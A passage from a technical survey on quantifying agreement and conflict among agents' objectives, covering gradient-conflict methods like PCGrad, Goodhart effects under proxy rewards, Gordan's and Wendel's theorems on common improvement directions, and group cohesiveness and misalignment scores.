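For example, at the state (0, 0.5), the two agents with different targets have gradients (2, −1) for A and (−2, −1) for B, with a cosine of −0.6. If B's utility is rescaled to make its gradient ten times as long, (−20, −10), the plain sum is (−18, −11). A small step in that direction harms A, because 2 × (−18) + (−1) × (−11) = −25. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.8, −1.6) and (−8, −16), whose sum, (−7.2, −17.6), helps both agents. If the two original gradients have equal lengths, PCGrad only makes their sum longer, without changing its direction. With two agents, a small PCGrad step never harms either one to first order, but with three or more, removing one conflict can create another.

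One objective can also dominate when agents learn by maximising a group total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* that following the gradient of the total reward in a two-player game neglected one player's interests.

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high, because a step then helps the dominant task less than expected and harms the other more. They don't claim that conflict is harmful on its own. They prove that under such conditions, one step of PCGrad reaches a total loss at least as low as one step along the plain sum of the gradients. But the theorem applies only to steps of at least 2/L times the gradient, where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the total loss. At that length, a step along the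 plain sum is no longer guaranteed to lower that loss. For very short steps, the plain sum lowers the total loss fastest per unit of distance.

PCGrad can also stop early. At (0.5, 0), the two agents' gradients are exactly opposed, so PCGrad removes both and stops, even though the total loss is 2.5 there and only 2 at the midpoint. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect random noise in the gradients to prevent it in practice. Stopping there is reasonable if the aim is to protect both agents, since moving to the midpoint would harm A.

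In the original experiments, PCGrad improved multi-task reinforcement learning results by more than 30 percentage points. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad depends on the random order of its projections, which suggests the part it removes isn't always the right one.

There have been many successors. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) projects gradients onto subspaces. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports the best average improvement among 13 multi-task methods on one benchmark, but the second-best average rank. *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) changes the update schedule instead of the gradients. It averages each task's recent gradients, links any two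 tasks whose averages have a cosine below a negative threshold, and never updates linked tasks in the same step. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library for learning to rank, includes 21 multi-task algorithms.

### Does correcting conflict help?

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, compared 16 methods, including equal weights. They first screened the methods on a problem in which the network had to classify one of two overlapping digits and redraw the other. PCGrad didn't make the shortlist, though they note that one example isn't a definitive test. The table shows their results as average percentage gains over training a separate network for each task.

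| Problem | Equal weights | Tuned fixed weights | Best specialised method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits (2 tasks) | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes (3 tasks) | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Molecules (11 tasks) | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

The specialised methods clearly beat equal weights on these problems, but fixed weights did almost as well. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing good weights rather than from responding to conflict at each step. However, the fixed weights came from runs of the specialised methods, so finding them also took computation.

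Gama and Grassi also measured interference, using the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on problems with two similar tasks and on a two-task version of the street scenes, where equal weights did as well as anything else. It was about 0.45 with three street-scene tasks and 0.3 with the molecules. They conclude that the measure correctly ranks the problems by how much specialised methods help. But if n tasks have gradients of equal length, all at right angles, each gradient's cosine with the mean is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The measure may therefore largely reflect the number of tasks. Unequal gradient lengths also lower it, which could explain why the digit problem scored below the two-task street scenes.

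The gradients of different tasks are often nearly orthogonal. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports this pattern and suggests that each task's similarity to the combined gradient matters more. In *TRINITY* (2026), a study of video highlights, the cosines were negative early in training and then settled near zero, with or without a method for reducing conflict. In the two-target example, by contrast, conflict appears late. In a large network, a cosine near zero is weak evidence about how two objectives relate, because two random directions among a million parameters typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001.

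An average cosine near zero does not show that joint training is harmless. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found that learning to predict resistivity could harm predictions of hardness, even though the average cosine between the two tasks was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The paper describes this as a possible slight conflict, which seems too strong because the average is so much smaller than the spread. Another possible cause of the harm is an imbalance in the data. As the number of resistivity samples rose from 5,000 to 25,000, the share of variation in hardness that the model explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

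How often objectives conflict is a separate measure from how strongly they conflict. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) defines a conflict rate as the share of training steps in which the gradients have a negative dot product. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a negative ratio of 53.8% and interprets this as confirming an intrinsic conflict between writing reports and meeting clinical constraints. But the cosine of two unrelated gradients is negative about half the time, so this figure is weak evidence on its own.

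The two gradients also have to come from the same examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used molecules with measurements for every task and found a correlation of 0.94 between gradient cosines and the tasks' empirical relationships. The correlation fell as the tasks shared fewer molecules. With no overlap, a cosine reflects differences between the molecules rather than between the tasks.

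Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, show what can happen when steps are long. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code, one after another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, lowered average performance by 23.1% from the original model's, while reinforcement learning raised it by 24.9%. They also compared the total change in parameters from training on each task alone. The cosine between different tasks' changes was about 0.00001 for reinforcement learning and between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value for fine-tuning.

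Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the near-right angles. But only some of the fine-tuning changes, such as those for mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. The others overlapped, and overlapping steps should help each other if the linear approximation holds. The fine-tuning changes were also about 250 times as long (7.4 against 0.03), so they may have gone beyond the range of the approximation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of angle from that of length.

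*GTA* (2025) combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for text classification. When the cosine between the two losses' gradients is negative, the algorithm drops the fine-tuning loss for that step, so it always resolves the conflict in favour of reinforcement learning.

### Agents that share a best state

*Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (Efroni, Kretzu and colleagues, 2025) studies losses that are all lowest at the same state. It assumes that each loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so moving straight towards the shared best state never raises any of them. The gradients of two such losses can't point in exactly opposite directions unless one of them is zero.

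Two agents' gradients can conflict even when the same point minimizes both losses. Suppose one agent's loss is x₁² and the other's is (x₁ + x₂)². Both losses are zero at (0, 0), but at (1, −3) their gradients are (2, 0) and (−4, −4), with a cosine of −0.71. So a negative cosine doesn't show that two agents have different goals, just as the cosine of 0.98 in the two-target example didn't show that those agents had the same goal.

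Efroni and colleagues ask how a learner can use this kind of agreement to reach the shared state faster. In one of their examples, each of two losses is steep along one coordinate and almost flat along the other. Following either loss alone is slow, but their average is equally steep in both directions. In another example, only one of many losses is steep in every direction, and averaging it with the rest slows the learner. One of their algorithms, CAMOO, therefore picks weights at each step that make the flattest direction of the combined loss as curved as possible. Another, PAMOO, uses no curvature, only the gradients and how far each loss is from its lowest value.

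Kretzu and colleagues extend the analysis to losses with many shared best states. They measure progress by the maximum gap, the largest distance between any objective's current value and its best value. With equal weights, this gap can grow with the square root of the number of objectives, while PAMOO's bound doesn't depend on that number. Efroni and colleagues tested the original two algorithms only on small networks that learned to copy another network, so the evidence for them outside theory is thin.

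The theory also covers approximate agreement, where some state brings every agent's loss within ε of its lowest value. The smallest such ε shows how much the agents must give up, which the local cosine can't measure. It is 1 for targets at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and one millionth for targets at (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0). Unlike the cosine, it requires the agents' losses to share a unit.

### When the approximation is exact

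In reinforcement learning, one choice of coordinates removes the curvature problem. If we take the state of the world to be how often a policy takes each action in each state, return is exactly linear, as in *STARC*'s geometry, and L is zero. The only limit on a step is that some policy must be able to achieve the resulting frequencies.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to explain why optimising a stand-in for the true reward often helps at first and then does harm. They measure the angle between the two rewards after applying the same projection as in *STARC*. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the solid, optimising the stand-in raises the true return at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and the true return may then fall.

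For example, let the stand-in reward be (1, 0) and the true reward be (0.6, 0.8), so the angle between them is about 53° and its cosine is 0.6. Inside the solid, each unit of movement along (1, 0) raises the true return by 0.6. Suppose training meets an edge that runs in the direction (0.6, −0.8). Each unit along the edge still raises the stand-in's return by 0.6 but lowers the true return by 0.28 (0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28). The true return now falls because the available directions have changed, even though the angle between the rewards is the same.

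Suppose we know only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the stand-in. A direction at an angle φ to the stand-in could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward, so moving in that direction might lower the true return if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the stand-in's return, per unit of distance, rises by less than sin θ times the length of its projected reward. In the example, sin θ is 0.8 and the rate along the edge is 0.6, so training stops at the edge. If θ were 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and training could safely continue.

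Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated worlds, with true and stand-in rewards at various angles. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented this in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle. In the example, a true reward of (0.6, −0.8) is at the same angle to the stand-in as (0.6, 0.8), but it would gain 1 for each unit along the edge where training stopped. The rule also depends on a correct upper limit for the angle. If the true angle is larger, training may do as much harm as it would without the rule.

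## When agreement between every pair guarantees a direction good for all

The measures so far compare two objectives at a time. For a group, we want to know whether the agents have a common improvement direction, a small change in the world that raises every agent's utility. Checking all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in a group of m agents is easy, but whether that is enough to find out depends on how closely each pair agrees.

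Suppose every objective is linear. Agent i then has a fixed vector gᵢ, not zero, and a change d alters its utility by exactly gᵢ·d. (For smooth objectives, the same results hold for short enough steps, with gradients as the vectors.)

### Three vectors 120° apart

Three software agents share 90 hours of computer time a week. Each has 30 hours, and its objective is to get as many as possible for its own team. Any two of them could gain 5 hours each by taking 10 from the third, so every pair has a change that helps both. But no change helps all three, because the total stays at 90.

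The agents' weights on the three teams' hours are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Since the changes in hours must add up to zero, only the part of each vector that remains after subtracting its mean has any effect. These parts are

$$\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)$$

Each of the three vectors has a squared length of 2/3, and any two have a dot product of −1/3, so every cosine is −0.5. The vectors lie in a plane, 120° apart, and sum to zero. The three agents' gains from any change d therefore sum to zero, so if two agents gain, the third loses as much as they gain together.

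No two of these vectors are exactly opposed, so the group has weak pairwise agreement. Such agreement guarantees a common improvement direction for two agents but not for three.

### When no cosine is negative

Strong pairwise agreement, where every cosine is zero or more, is enough for any number of agents. To prove this, divide each vector by its length to get a unit vector eᵢ, and let s be the sum of all the unit vectors. If the world moves along s, agent i's gain is proportional to

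$$e_i\cdot s=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

The 1 is the agent's dot product with itself. The other terms are zero or more, so every agent gains.

In the street example, the cosines were 0.28, 0.96 and 0. The unit vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for the grocer's agent, (0.8, −0.6) for the residents' and (0.6, 0.8) for the courier's. They sum to (2.2, 0.8), or 2.2 parts resurfacing to 0.8 parts night deliveries. Their dot products with this sum are all positive (2.24, 1.28 and 1.96), so all three agents gain.

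The proof also works without dividing by the gradients' lengths, because gᵢ·gᵢ is positive and the other dot products still can't be negative, so nobody has to decide how one agent's utility compares with another's. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) presents a training method that uses this. If no pair of gradients conflicts, the method averages them. Otherwise, it moves each gradient to the nearest direction that harms no objective before averaging.

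As with two agents, changing the features' units changes the cosines but not whether a common improvement direction exists. So finding one set of coordinates in which no cosine is negative is enough to show that such a direction exists.

Conversely, if a common improvement direction exists, it can serve as one axis, with the other axes perpendicular to it. Every agent's vector then has a positive weight on that axis. Enlarging the axis's unit increases these weights until they dominate the vectors, so all the pairwise cosines approach 1. A group therefore has a common improvement direction exactly when some linear choice of coordinates gives it strong pairwise agreement.

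### How negative the cosines can be

The same sum gives a sharper rule. If every cosine among m agents is greater than −1/(m − 1), then the m − 1 cosines in the formula add up to more than −1, so every eᵢ·s is positive and moving along s helps every agent.

| Agents | Every cosine must exceed | Every angle must be below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.33 | 109.5° |
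| 11 | −0.1 | 95.7° |
| 101 | −0.01 | 90.6° |

For two agents, the rule is the same as weak pairwise agreement. As the group grows, the threshold rises towards zero, so no fixed threshold below zero works for groups of every size.

The threshold can't be any lower. Suppose m agents divide a fixed total, each wanting more for itself. Once the mean is subtracted, each agent's vector has 1 − 1/m in its own position and −1/m in the others. Its squared length is 1 − 1/m, and its dot product with any other agent's vector is −1/m, so every cosine is −1/(m − 1). The vectors sum to zero, so no direction helps everyone. They point from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners. This shape is an equilateral triangle for three agents, a regular tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for larger groups. Any smaller group of these agents could still gain at the expense of the rest.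 The full group is therefore a minimal conflicting set, meaning that its members cannot all be satisfied together, but those of any smaller subset can.

The signs of the cosines aren't enough to determine whether some direction helps every agent. If three agents' cosines are all −0.3, each agent's dot product with s, the sum of their unit vectors, is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, and everyone gains. If the cosines are all −0.5, each dot product is zero and no direction helps everyone. Vectors with cosines of −0.3 are about 107° apart and spread like the legs of a tripod, so a step along the tripod's axis towards the feet helps all three agents. At 120°, where the cosines are −0.5, the legs lie flat and a step along the axis helps no one.

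A group can fail the rule and still have a common improvement direction. Suppose two agents have identical objectives and a third agent's vector is at 150° to theirs, giving a cosine of −0.87. The plain sum harms the third agent, because 1 − 0.87 − 0.87 is negative. But the direction halfway between, at 75° to each vector, has a cosine of 0.26 with all three. The plain sum fails because it includes the shared objective twice and the third agent's only once. Doubling the third agent's weight produces the halfway direction.

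### Gordan's theorem

Different groups need different weights, and for some groups no weights work. Paul Gordan proved a theorem in 1873 that separates the two cases. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* states it as a pair of alternatives, of which exactly one holds for any list of vectors. Either some direction d satisfies

$$g_i\cdot d>0\quad\text{for every } i$$

or there are weights λᵢ, all zero or more and not all zero, with

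$$\sum_i\lambda_i g_i=0$$

One half of the proof is short. If such weights exist, the weighted gains λᵢ(gᵢ·d) add up to zero for every d, so the gains gᵢ·d can't all be positive.

For the other half, let p be the point closest to zero in the vectors' convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If no weights balance the vectors, p isn't zero. Moving from p towards any gᵢ stays inside the hull, so it can't bring us closer to zero, and therefore p·(gᵢ − p) is at least zero. So gᵢ·p is at least ‖p‖², which is positive, and p is a common improvement direction. When the vectors have unit length, the length of p also shows how good the shared direction is. *APFEx* (2025), a paper on fairness across overlapping social groups, proves the same equivalence by finding a flat surface that separates the hull from zero.

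Gordan's theorem explains why the full table of cosines settles the question. With unit vectors, the squared length of a weighted sum is

$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_i\lambda_i e_i\Bigr\rVert^2=\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\lambda_j\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

A common improvement direction exists unless some allowed weights make this zero. The right side depends only on the weights and cosines, so if two groups have the same table of cosines, either both have such a direction or neither does, even if their agents have quite different objectives.

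For linear objectives, if we multiply each agent's utility by its balancing weight, the total is the same in every state of the world. So a group lacks a common improvement direction exactly when some or all of its members are in a constant-sum game after rescaling, like the agents sharing the computer. For other smooth objectives, this is true only to first order.

A Pareto improvement can exist even when no change helps every agent, which is the kind of change Gordan's theorem covers. If two agents are exactly opposed and a third agent's vector is at right angles to both, moving along the third vector helps the third agent and harms nobody. By Stiemke's theorem, a companion to Gordan's, a direction that helps at least one agent and harms none exists unless the vectors sum to zero with weights that are all strictly positive.

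### When the common directions run out

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation call a state Pareto stationary when the gradients of several losses balance in this way. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) uses Gordan's theorem to show that these are exactly the states with no direction that lowers every loss. If every loss is convex, no change from such a state, however large, can lower them all. Otherwise, a large change may still lower every loss, even though no small step does.

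Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* that an algorithm approaches Pareto stationarity if its steps are small enough and each step's direction conflicts with no objective and is a weighted average of the gradients. After T steps, the smallest distance so far between zero and the gradients' convex hull is at most a constant divided by √T. Sampaio proves that, without convexity, no method using only values and gradients can improve on this rate in the worst case, so getting a hundred times closer can take ten thousand times as many steps.

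Hu and colleagues also give an example in which fixing conflicts one pair at a time goes wrong. The three gradients are

$$(1,\sqrt3,0.1),\quad(-2,0,0.1),\quad(1,-\sqrt3,0.1)$$

These vectors can represent the directions in which three agents want to move. They are almost 120° apart, but a slight tilt in the third coordinate puts every cosine at about −0.496, just above the threshold of −0.5. Their sum is (0, 0, 0.3), which helps every agent a little. PCGrad, which corrects conflicts in this way, produces about (0, −0.28, 0.22) if it takes the gradients in the order listed. This direction has a dot product of −0.47 with the first gradient, so it makes the first agent worse off.

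PCGrad fails here because it makes only one pass, and removing one conflict can bring back another. Hu and colleagues describe a variant that keeps projecting until each adjusted gradient conflicts with none of the originals.

### How many agents to check at once

In n dimensions, any group without a common improvement direction contains n + 1 or fewer agents who lack one among themselves, so a minimal conflicting set has at most n + 1 members. Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911 that if a point in n-dimensional space lies in the convex hull of a set, it also lies in the convex hull of at most n + 1 of the set's points. The bound on agents follows from applying his theorem to the point zero.

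To see why, suppose k agents' vectors balance with positive weights, and k is at least n + 2. In n dimensions, k vectors satisfy at least two independent balancing equations, though the second may have negative coefficients. We can add a growing multiple of the second equation to the first, or subtract it, until a weight first reaches zero. The other weights are still zero or more, and they aren't all zero because the equations are independent. The vectors now balance without at least one agent, and repeating this leaves n + 1 agents or fewer.

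On a line, then, checking pairs is enough. In the street example there are two features, so a larger group of agents would require checking every group of three. Thirty agents form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. With ten features, one would have to check more than 54 million groups of 11, and it is much faster to test the whole group at once with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Carathéodory's theorem is still useful for explaining a failure, because it guarantees that one can point to at most 11 agents who conflict. (Helly's theorem gives a similar guarantee for sets of acceptable options.)

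The number n + 1 can't be smaller. The n + 1 vectors of a regular simplex in n dimensions have no common improvement direction, but any n of them do, because a direction can help those n agents if it makes the remaining one worse off.

Vectors always have a common improvement direction if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (negative weights included). This is because their weighted sum is zero only when every weight is zero. A dozen training tasks in a network with a million parameters will almost always have linearly independent gradients, so we learn little about the tasks from the fact that some step would help them all. The benefit can also be tiny. In the example from Hu and colleagues, the best shared direction has a cosine of only about 0.05 with each gradient.

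### Agreement along a chain

Two objectives can each have a positive cosine with a third and still conflict, so every pair needs checking. In the earlier example, the objectives at 0° and 120° both agree with the one at 60° but conflict with each other.

Angles limit how far agreement can fall along a chain. Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass (2011) show that the angle whose cosine is a correlation obeys the triangle inequality. If A and B are at an angle a, and B and C are at an angle b, then A and C are at an angle of at most a + b. John D. Cook's *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the exact relation,

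$$\cos c=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b\cos\gamma$$

where c is the angle between A and C, and γ is the angle at B between the arcs that lead to A and C on a sphere. The lowest possible value of cos c is cos(a + b), which is positive if a + b is below 90°. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* states the same condition in terms of the correlations. Two positive cosines force the third to be positive exactly when

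$$\cos^2 a+\cos^2 b>1$$

If the two known cosines are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the third is positive. Two cosines of 0.9 guarantee a third of at least 0.62, slightly better than the 0.6 that follows from the triangle inequality for EPIC's distance. The street example is exactly on the boundary because the grocer's agent has cosines of 0.28 and 0.96 with the other two agents, and the squares of these cosines add up to 1. The other two agents are at a right angle to each other.

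Ignoring the sign of a correlation doesn't make it transitive either. *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) shows that a distance based on the correlation's absolute value violates the triangle inequality, although the third distance is never more than twice the sum of the other two. Such a distance also treats exactly opposed objectives as identical, so it isn't suitable for measuring agreement.

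The typical case is better than the worst case, which a guarantee has to cover. *When is correlation transitive?* proves that when the vectors point in random directions, positive correlation tends to carry over to the third pair. In Cook's formula, cos γ is then positive as often as negative, so the third cosine averages cos a cos b. For two cosines of 0.5, the average is 0.25. In the plane, the third cosine is either 1 or −0.5, but in a thousand dimensions cos γ is usually so close to zero that the third cosine is within a few hundredths of 0.25.

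Even without transitivity, a group has a common improvement direction if one agent has a positive cosine with every other agent. That agent's vector is such a direction, even if the others conflict among themselves. In the chain above, moving along the 60° vector helps all three agents. Confirming that a particular agent among thirty agrees with all the others takes 29 comparisons, while checking every pair takes 435. Some groups, such as the three agents whose cosines are all −0.3, have no such agent but still have a common improvement direction.

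### Random objectives

How often does a group of agents have a common improvement direction by chance? Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, found an exact answer. For m random vectors in n dimensions, the probability is

$$P=\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{j}$$

Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state the conditions precisely. Reversing any of the vectors must leave their joint distribution the same, and any n of the vectors must be linearly independent with probability 1. The vectors needn't be statistically independent, and their lengths don't matter.

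The formula comes from counting. If the m vectors are fixed up to their signs, there are 2ᵐ equally likely ways to choose the signs. For each vector, the flat surface through zero at right angles to it separates the changes that help an agent with that vector from those that help an agent with the reversed vector. These surfaces divide the space into regions, and each region contains the common improvement directions for one choice of signs. The probability that a common improvement direction exists is therefore the number of regions divided by 2ᵐ. In the plane, three lines through zero make six regions, so the probability for three random agents is 6/8, or 75%.

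Kabluchko and Tarasov give a different proof. They move the vectors continuously and count the choices of signs for which the convex hull of the signed vectors contains zero. Whenever this adds one choice to the count, it removes another, so the total is the same for nearly all vectors and can be found from one convenient example.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out that Wendel's probability is also the chance of getting at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With ten dimensions, this gives the following probabilities:

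| Agents | Chance of a common improvement direction |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% |
| 11 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

Thirty random agents in ten dimensions have a common improvement direction only about 3% of the time. But every pair of them almost certainly has one, because two random vectors have zero probability of being exactly opposed. Every group of ten almost certainly has one too. Weak pairwise agreement, where each pair has some common improvement direction, is therefore almost no evidence that a large group has one. Strong pairwise agreement, where all 435 pairwise cosines are positive, would guarantee a common direction for the group, but it almost never happens by chance because each cosine is as likely to be negative as positive.

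The chance that some direction is good for all agents is always one half when there are twice as many agents as dimensions. In high dimensions, the chance drops abruptly around that point. With 10,000 dimensions, it falls from about 98% for 19,700 agents to about 2% for 20,300. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that this drop occurs when the ratio of agents to dimensions is within an amount proportional to 1/√n of 2, where n is the number of dimensions. It also extends Wendel's formula to vectors whose entries take only a few values, such as 1 and −1. Such vectors may be linearly dependent, which introduces an error into the formula, but the error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

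Wendel's symmetry condition is pessimistic for real agents. It implies that an agent is as likely to want the exact opposite of something as to want it, whereas designers usually build assistants for overlapping purposes. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a result by Wagner and Welzl that makes Wendel's formula a lower limit. If the agents are independent draws from any smooth distribution of objectives, their chance of having a common improvement direction is at least the chance Wendel's formula gives. The two are equal only if every direction would help exactly half of the population. The limit doesn't hold without independence. The three agents sharing a computer are competing for the same hours, so their chance is zero rather than 75%.

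Hayakawa and colleagues also show what happens when some direction suits most of a population. Take the direction that benefits the largest share, and let α be the share that doesn't gain from it. If N is the smallest group size at which the chance of a common improvement direction is one half or less, then

$$\tfrac12\le\alpha N\le 3n+1$$

Suppose the best direction in ten dimensions helps 99% of the population, so α is 0.01. Then N is between 50 and 3,100. For a sample of at least 3,000 agents from this population, the chance that some direction helps them all is below one in a thousand.

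## Single scores for a whole group

Testing whether a group has a common improvement direction gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish agents who agree about almost everything from agents who can barely find a change that benefits them all. A score can, and researchers have proposed several. Some are the average pairwise cosine in another form, so they can miss a single agent who disagrees with everyone else.

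### The average cosine and the length of the mean

Give each of m agents a vector of length 1, and let c be the average of the cosines over all pairs. Instead of averaging the cosines, one can average the vectors and measure the length of the result, R. If all the agents point the same way, R is 1, and if their vectors cancel out, R is 0. The squared length of the vectors' sum is m²R². It consists of m dot products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and m(m − 1) cosines between different agents, so

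$$R^2=\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}$$

For the three street agents, c is about 0.41 and R is 0.78. The values of c and the group size determine R, so R adds no information to the pairwise average.

Since R² can't be negative, the average cosine c can't fall below −1/(m − 1). Among 101 agents, this minimum is −0.01, which means that the vectors cancel completely but could be mistaken for near-indifference. R is easier to interpret because it can reach both 0 and 1 in a group of any size.

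If every agent's gradient has length 1, R is also the highest average gain per unit of distance that the group can get by moving in any direction. The average gain along a direction is the direction's dot product with the mean vector, which is largest when the two point the same way. R is therefore the average cosine between the agents' gradients and their mean, so Gama and Grassi's interference measure equals R when the tasks' gradients are equally long.

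The average can be high even when one agent completely opposes the others. If 99 agents have identical objectives and the hundredth has the opposite one, c is 0.96 and R is 0.98, but no change helps all hundred. The earlier group of two identical agents and a third at 150° to them has a common improvement direction, even though its average cosine is −0.24.

### Scores for rankings

Kendall's W is a standard score for agents who rank the same n options. Add up the positions that each option receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. If nobody ranks two options equally, then

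$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3-n)}$$

Subtracting the mean from each agent's list of positions gives a centered list with a squared length of (n³ − n)/12, and S is the squared length of the sum of these centered lists. W is therefore R² for rankings, and it equals (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, where r is the average Spearman correlation. For the two agents dividing the computer, the options' positions add up to 4, 4, 4 and 8, so S is 12 and W is 0.6. Their Spearman correlation of 0.2 gives the same result, (1 + 0.2)/2.

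The average of Kendall's rank correlation simplifies in a similar way. For any two options, let k be the majority's lead as a share of the group, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Each pair of agents scores 1 if they order the two options the same way and −1 if they order them oppositely. The average score over all pairs of agents is (mk² − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of agents. Averaging this over all pairs of options gives the average rank correlation, which therefore depends only on m and the mean of k².

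Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2016), in *Do we agree?*, argue that combining the distances between pairs of agents loses important information. They start from axioms that a measure of group cohesiveness should satisfy and derive a family of measures that treat the group as a whole. In an earlier version (2010), they describe the result as a weighted mean of the leads themselves, where each weight depends on the importance of the pair of options.

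Two groups of four agents show the difference. In the first, the rankings of options A to D are ABCD, ABDC, CDAB and DCAB. All four agents rank A above B, and they split evenly on the other five pairs. In the second, the rankings are ABCD (twice), ADBC and DCBA. The agents aren't unanimous on any pair, but they split three to one on four of the six. The average Kendall correlation is −0.11 in both groups, but with equal weights, the mean lead is 1/6 in the first group and 1/3 in the second.

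Which group is more cohesive depends on how much one agent's change of mind should count. With squared leads, a shift from 2–2 to 3–1 adds 0.25 and a shift from 3–1 to 4–0 adds 0.75, so the switch that makes the group unanimous counts three times as much. With plain leads, each shift adds 0.5. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012) make this choice explicit in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*. Their axioms lead to a family of measures with one parameter, which sets how the effect of one agent's switch between two options depends on how many of the others are on each side. In the published version, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2013) show that the family's main members match measures that earlier researchers had built in two seemingly unrelated ways.

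### The chance that two agents conflict

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model of public controversy to mixed groups of people and AI systems. Each agent has at most one goal, rather than a vector, in each problem area, such as grocery shopping. Any two goals have a conflict value, which is the probability that they are incompatible. The group's misalignment in an area is the chance that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals, which equals the average conflict value over all pairs of agents.

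If different goals always exclude one another, only the number of agents behind each goal matters. With N agents in total and N_g of them holding goal g,

$$\text{misalignment}=\frac{\sum_{g<h}2\,N_g\,N_h}{N\,(N-1)}$$

Kierans and colleagues describe (k − 1)/k as an upper limit on the score when k goals are equally common, which would be 0.5 for two goals. But their exact formula for N agents split evenly gives N/(N − 1) times this figure, so the stated limit is only correct for very large groups. Two agents with opposed goals score 1, and four agents split evenly between two goals score 0.67. Four agents split three to one score 0.5.

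The misalignment score is closely related to the average cosine, c. Suppose we define the conflict between two agents as (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 when their objectives point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The group's misalignment is then (1 − c)/2.

To combine several problem areas, the model gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for each area, based on how much the agent cares about it. It multiplies each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, √(w₁w₂), and then averages the areas' scores. A conflict therefore counts for little if one agent hardly cares about the area, and not at all if that agent's weight is 0.

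Kierans and colleagues ran five sets of simulations to see how the score behaves:

- When they assigned three mutually exclusive goals at random, the score varied widely in small groups and settled near 2/3 in large ones, whether there was one problem area or five.
- With more goals, the score settled at a higher level, (k − 1)/k for k goals.
- Lowering the weight of one goal's supporters to zero removed the misalignment in an area with two goals. (With four equally common goals, the formula gives a fall from 0.75 to 0.375, because the other three groups still conflict.)
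- The score was highest when the goals had equal numbers of supporters, and fell as one goal came to dominate.
- Problem areas with the same average level of conflict gave similar scores, however the conflict was distributed among them.

These results mainly confirm the algebra. Two agents who each pick one of three goals at random pick different ones with probability 2/3, so the expected score is 2/3 for any group of two or more. The score varies less around that value as the group grows. The simulations are a useful check that the score moves in sensible directions, but they don't test it against any independent measure of how groups fare.

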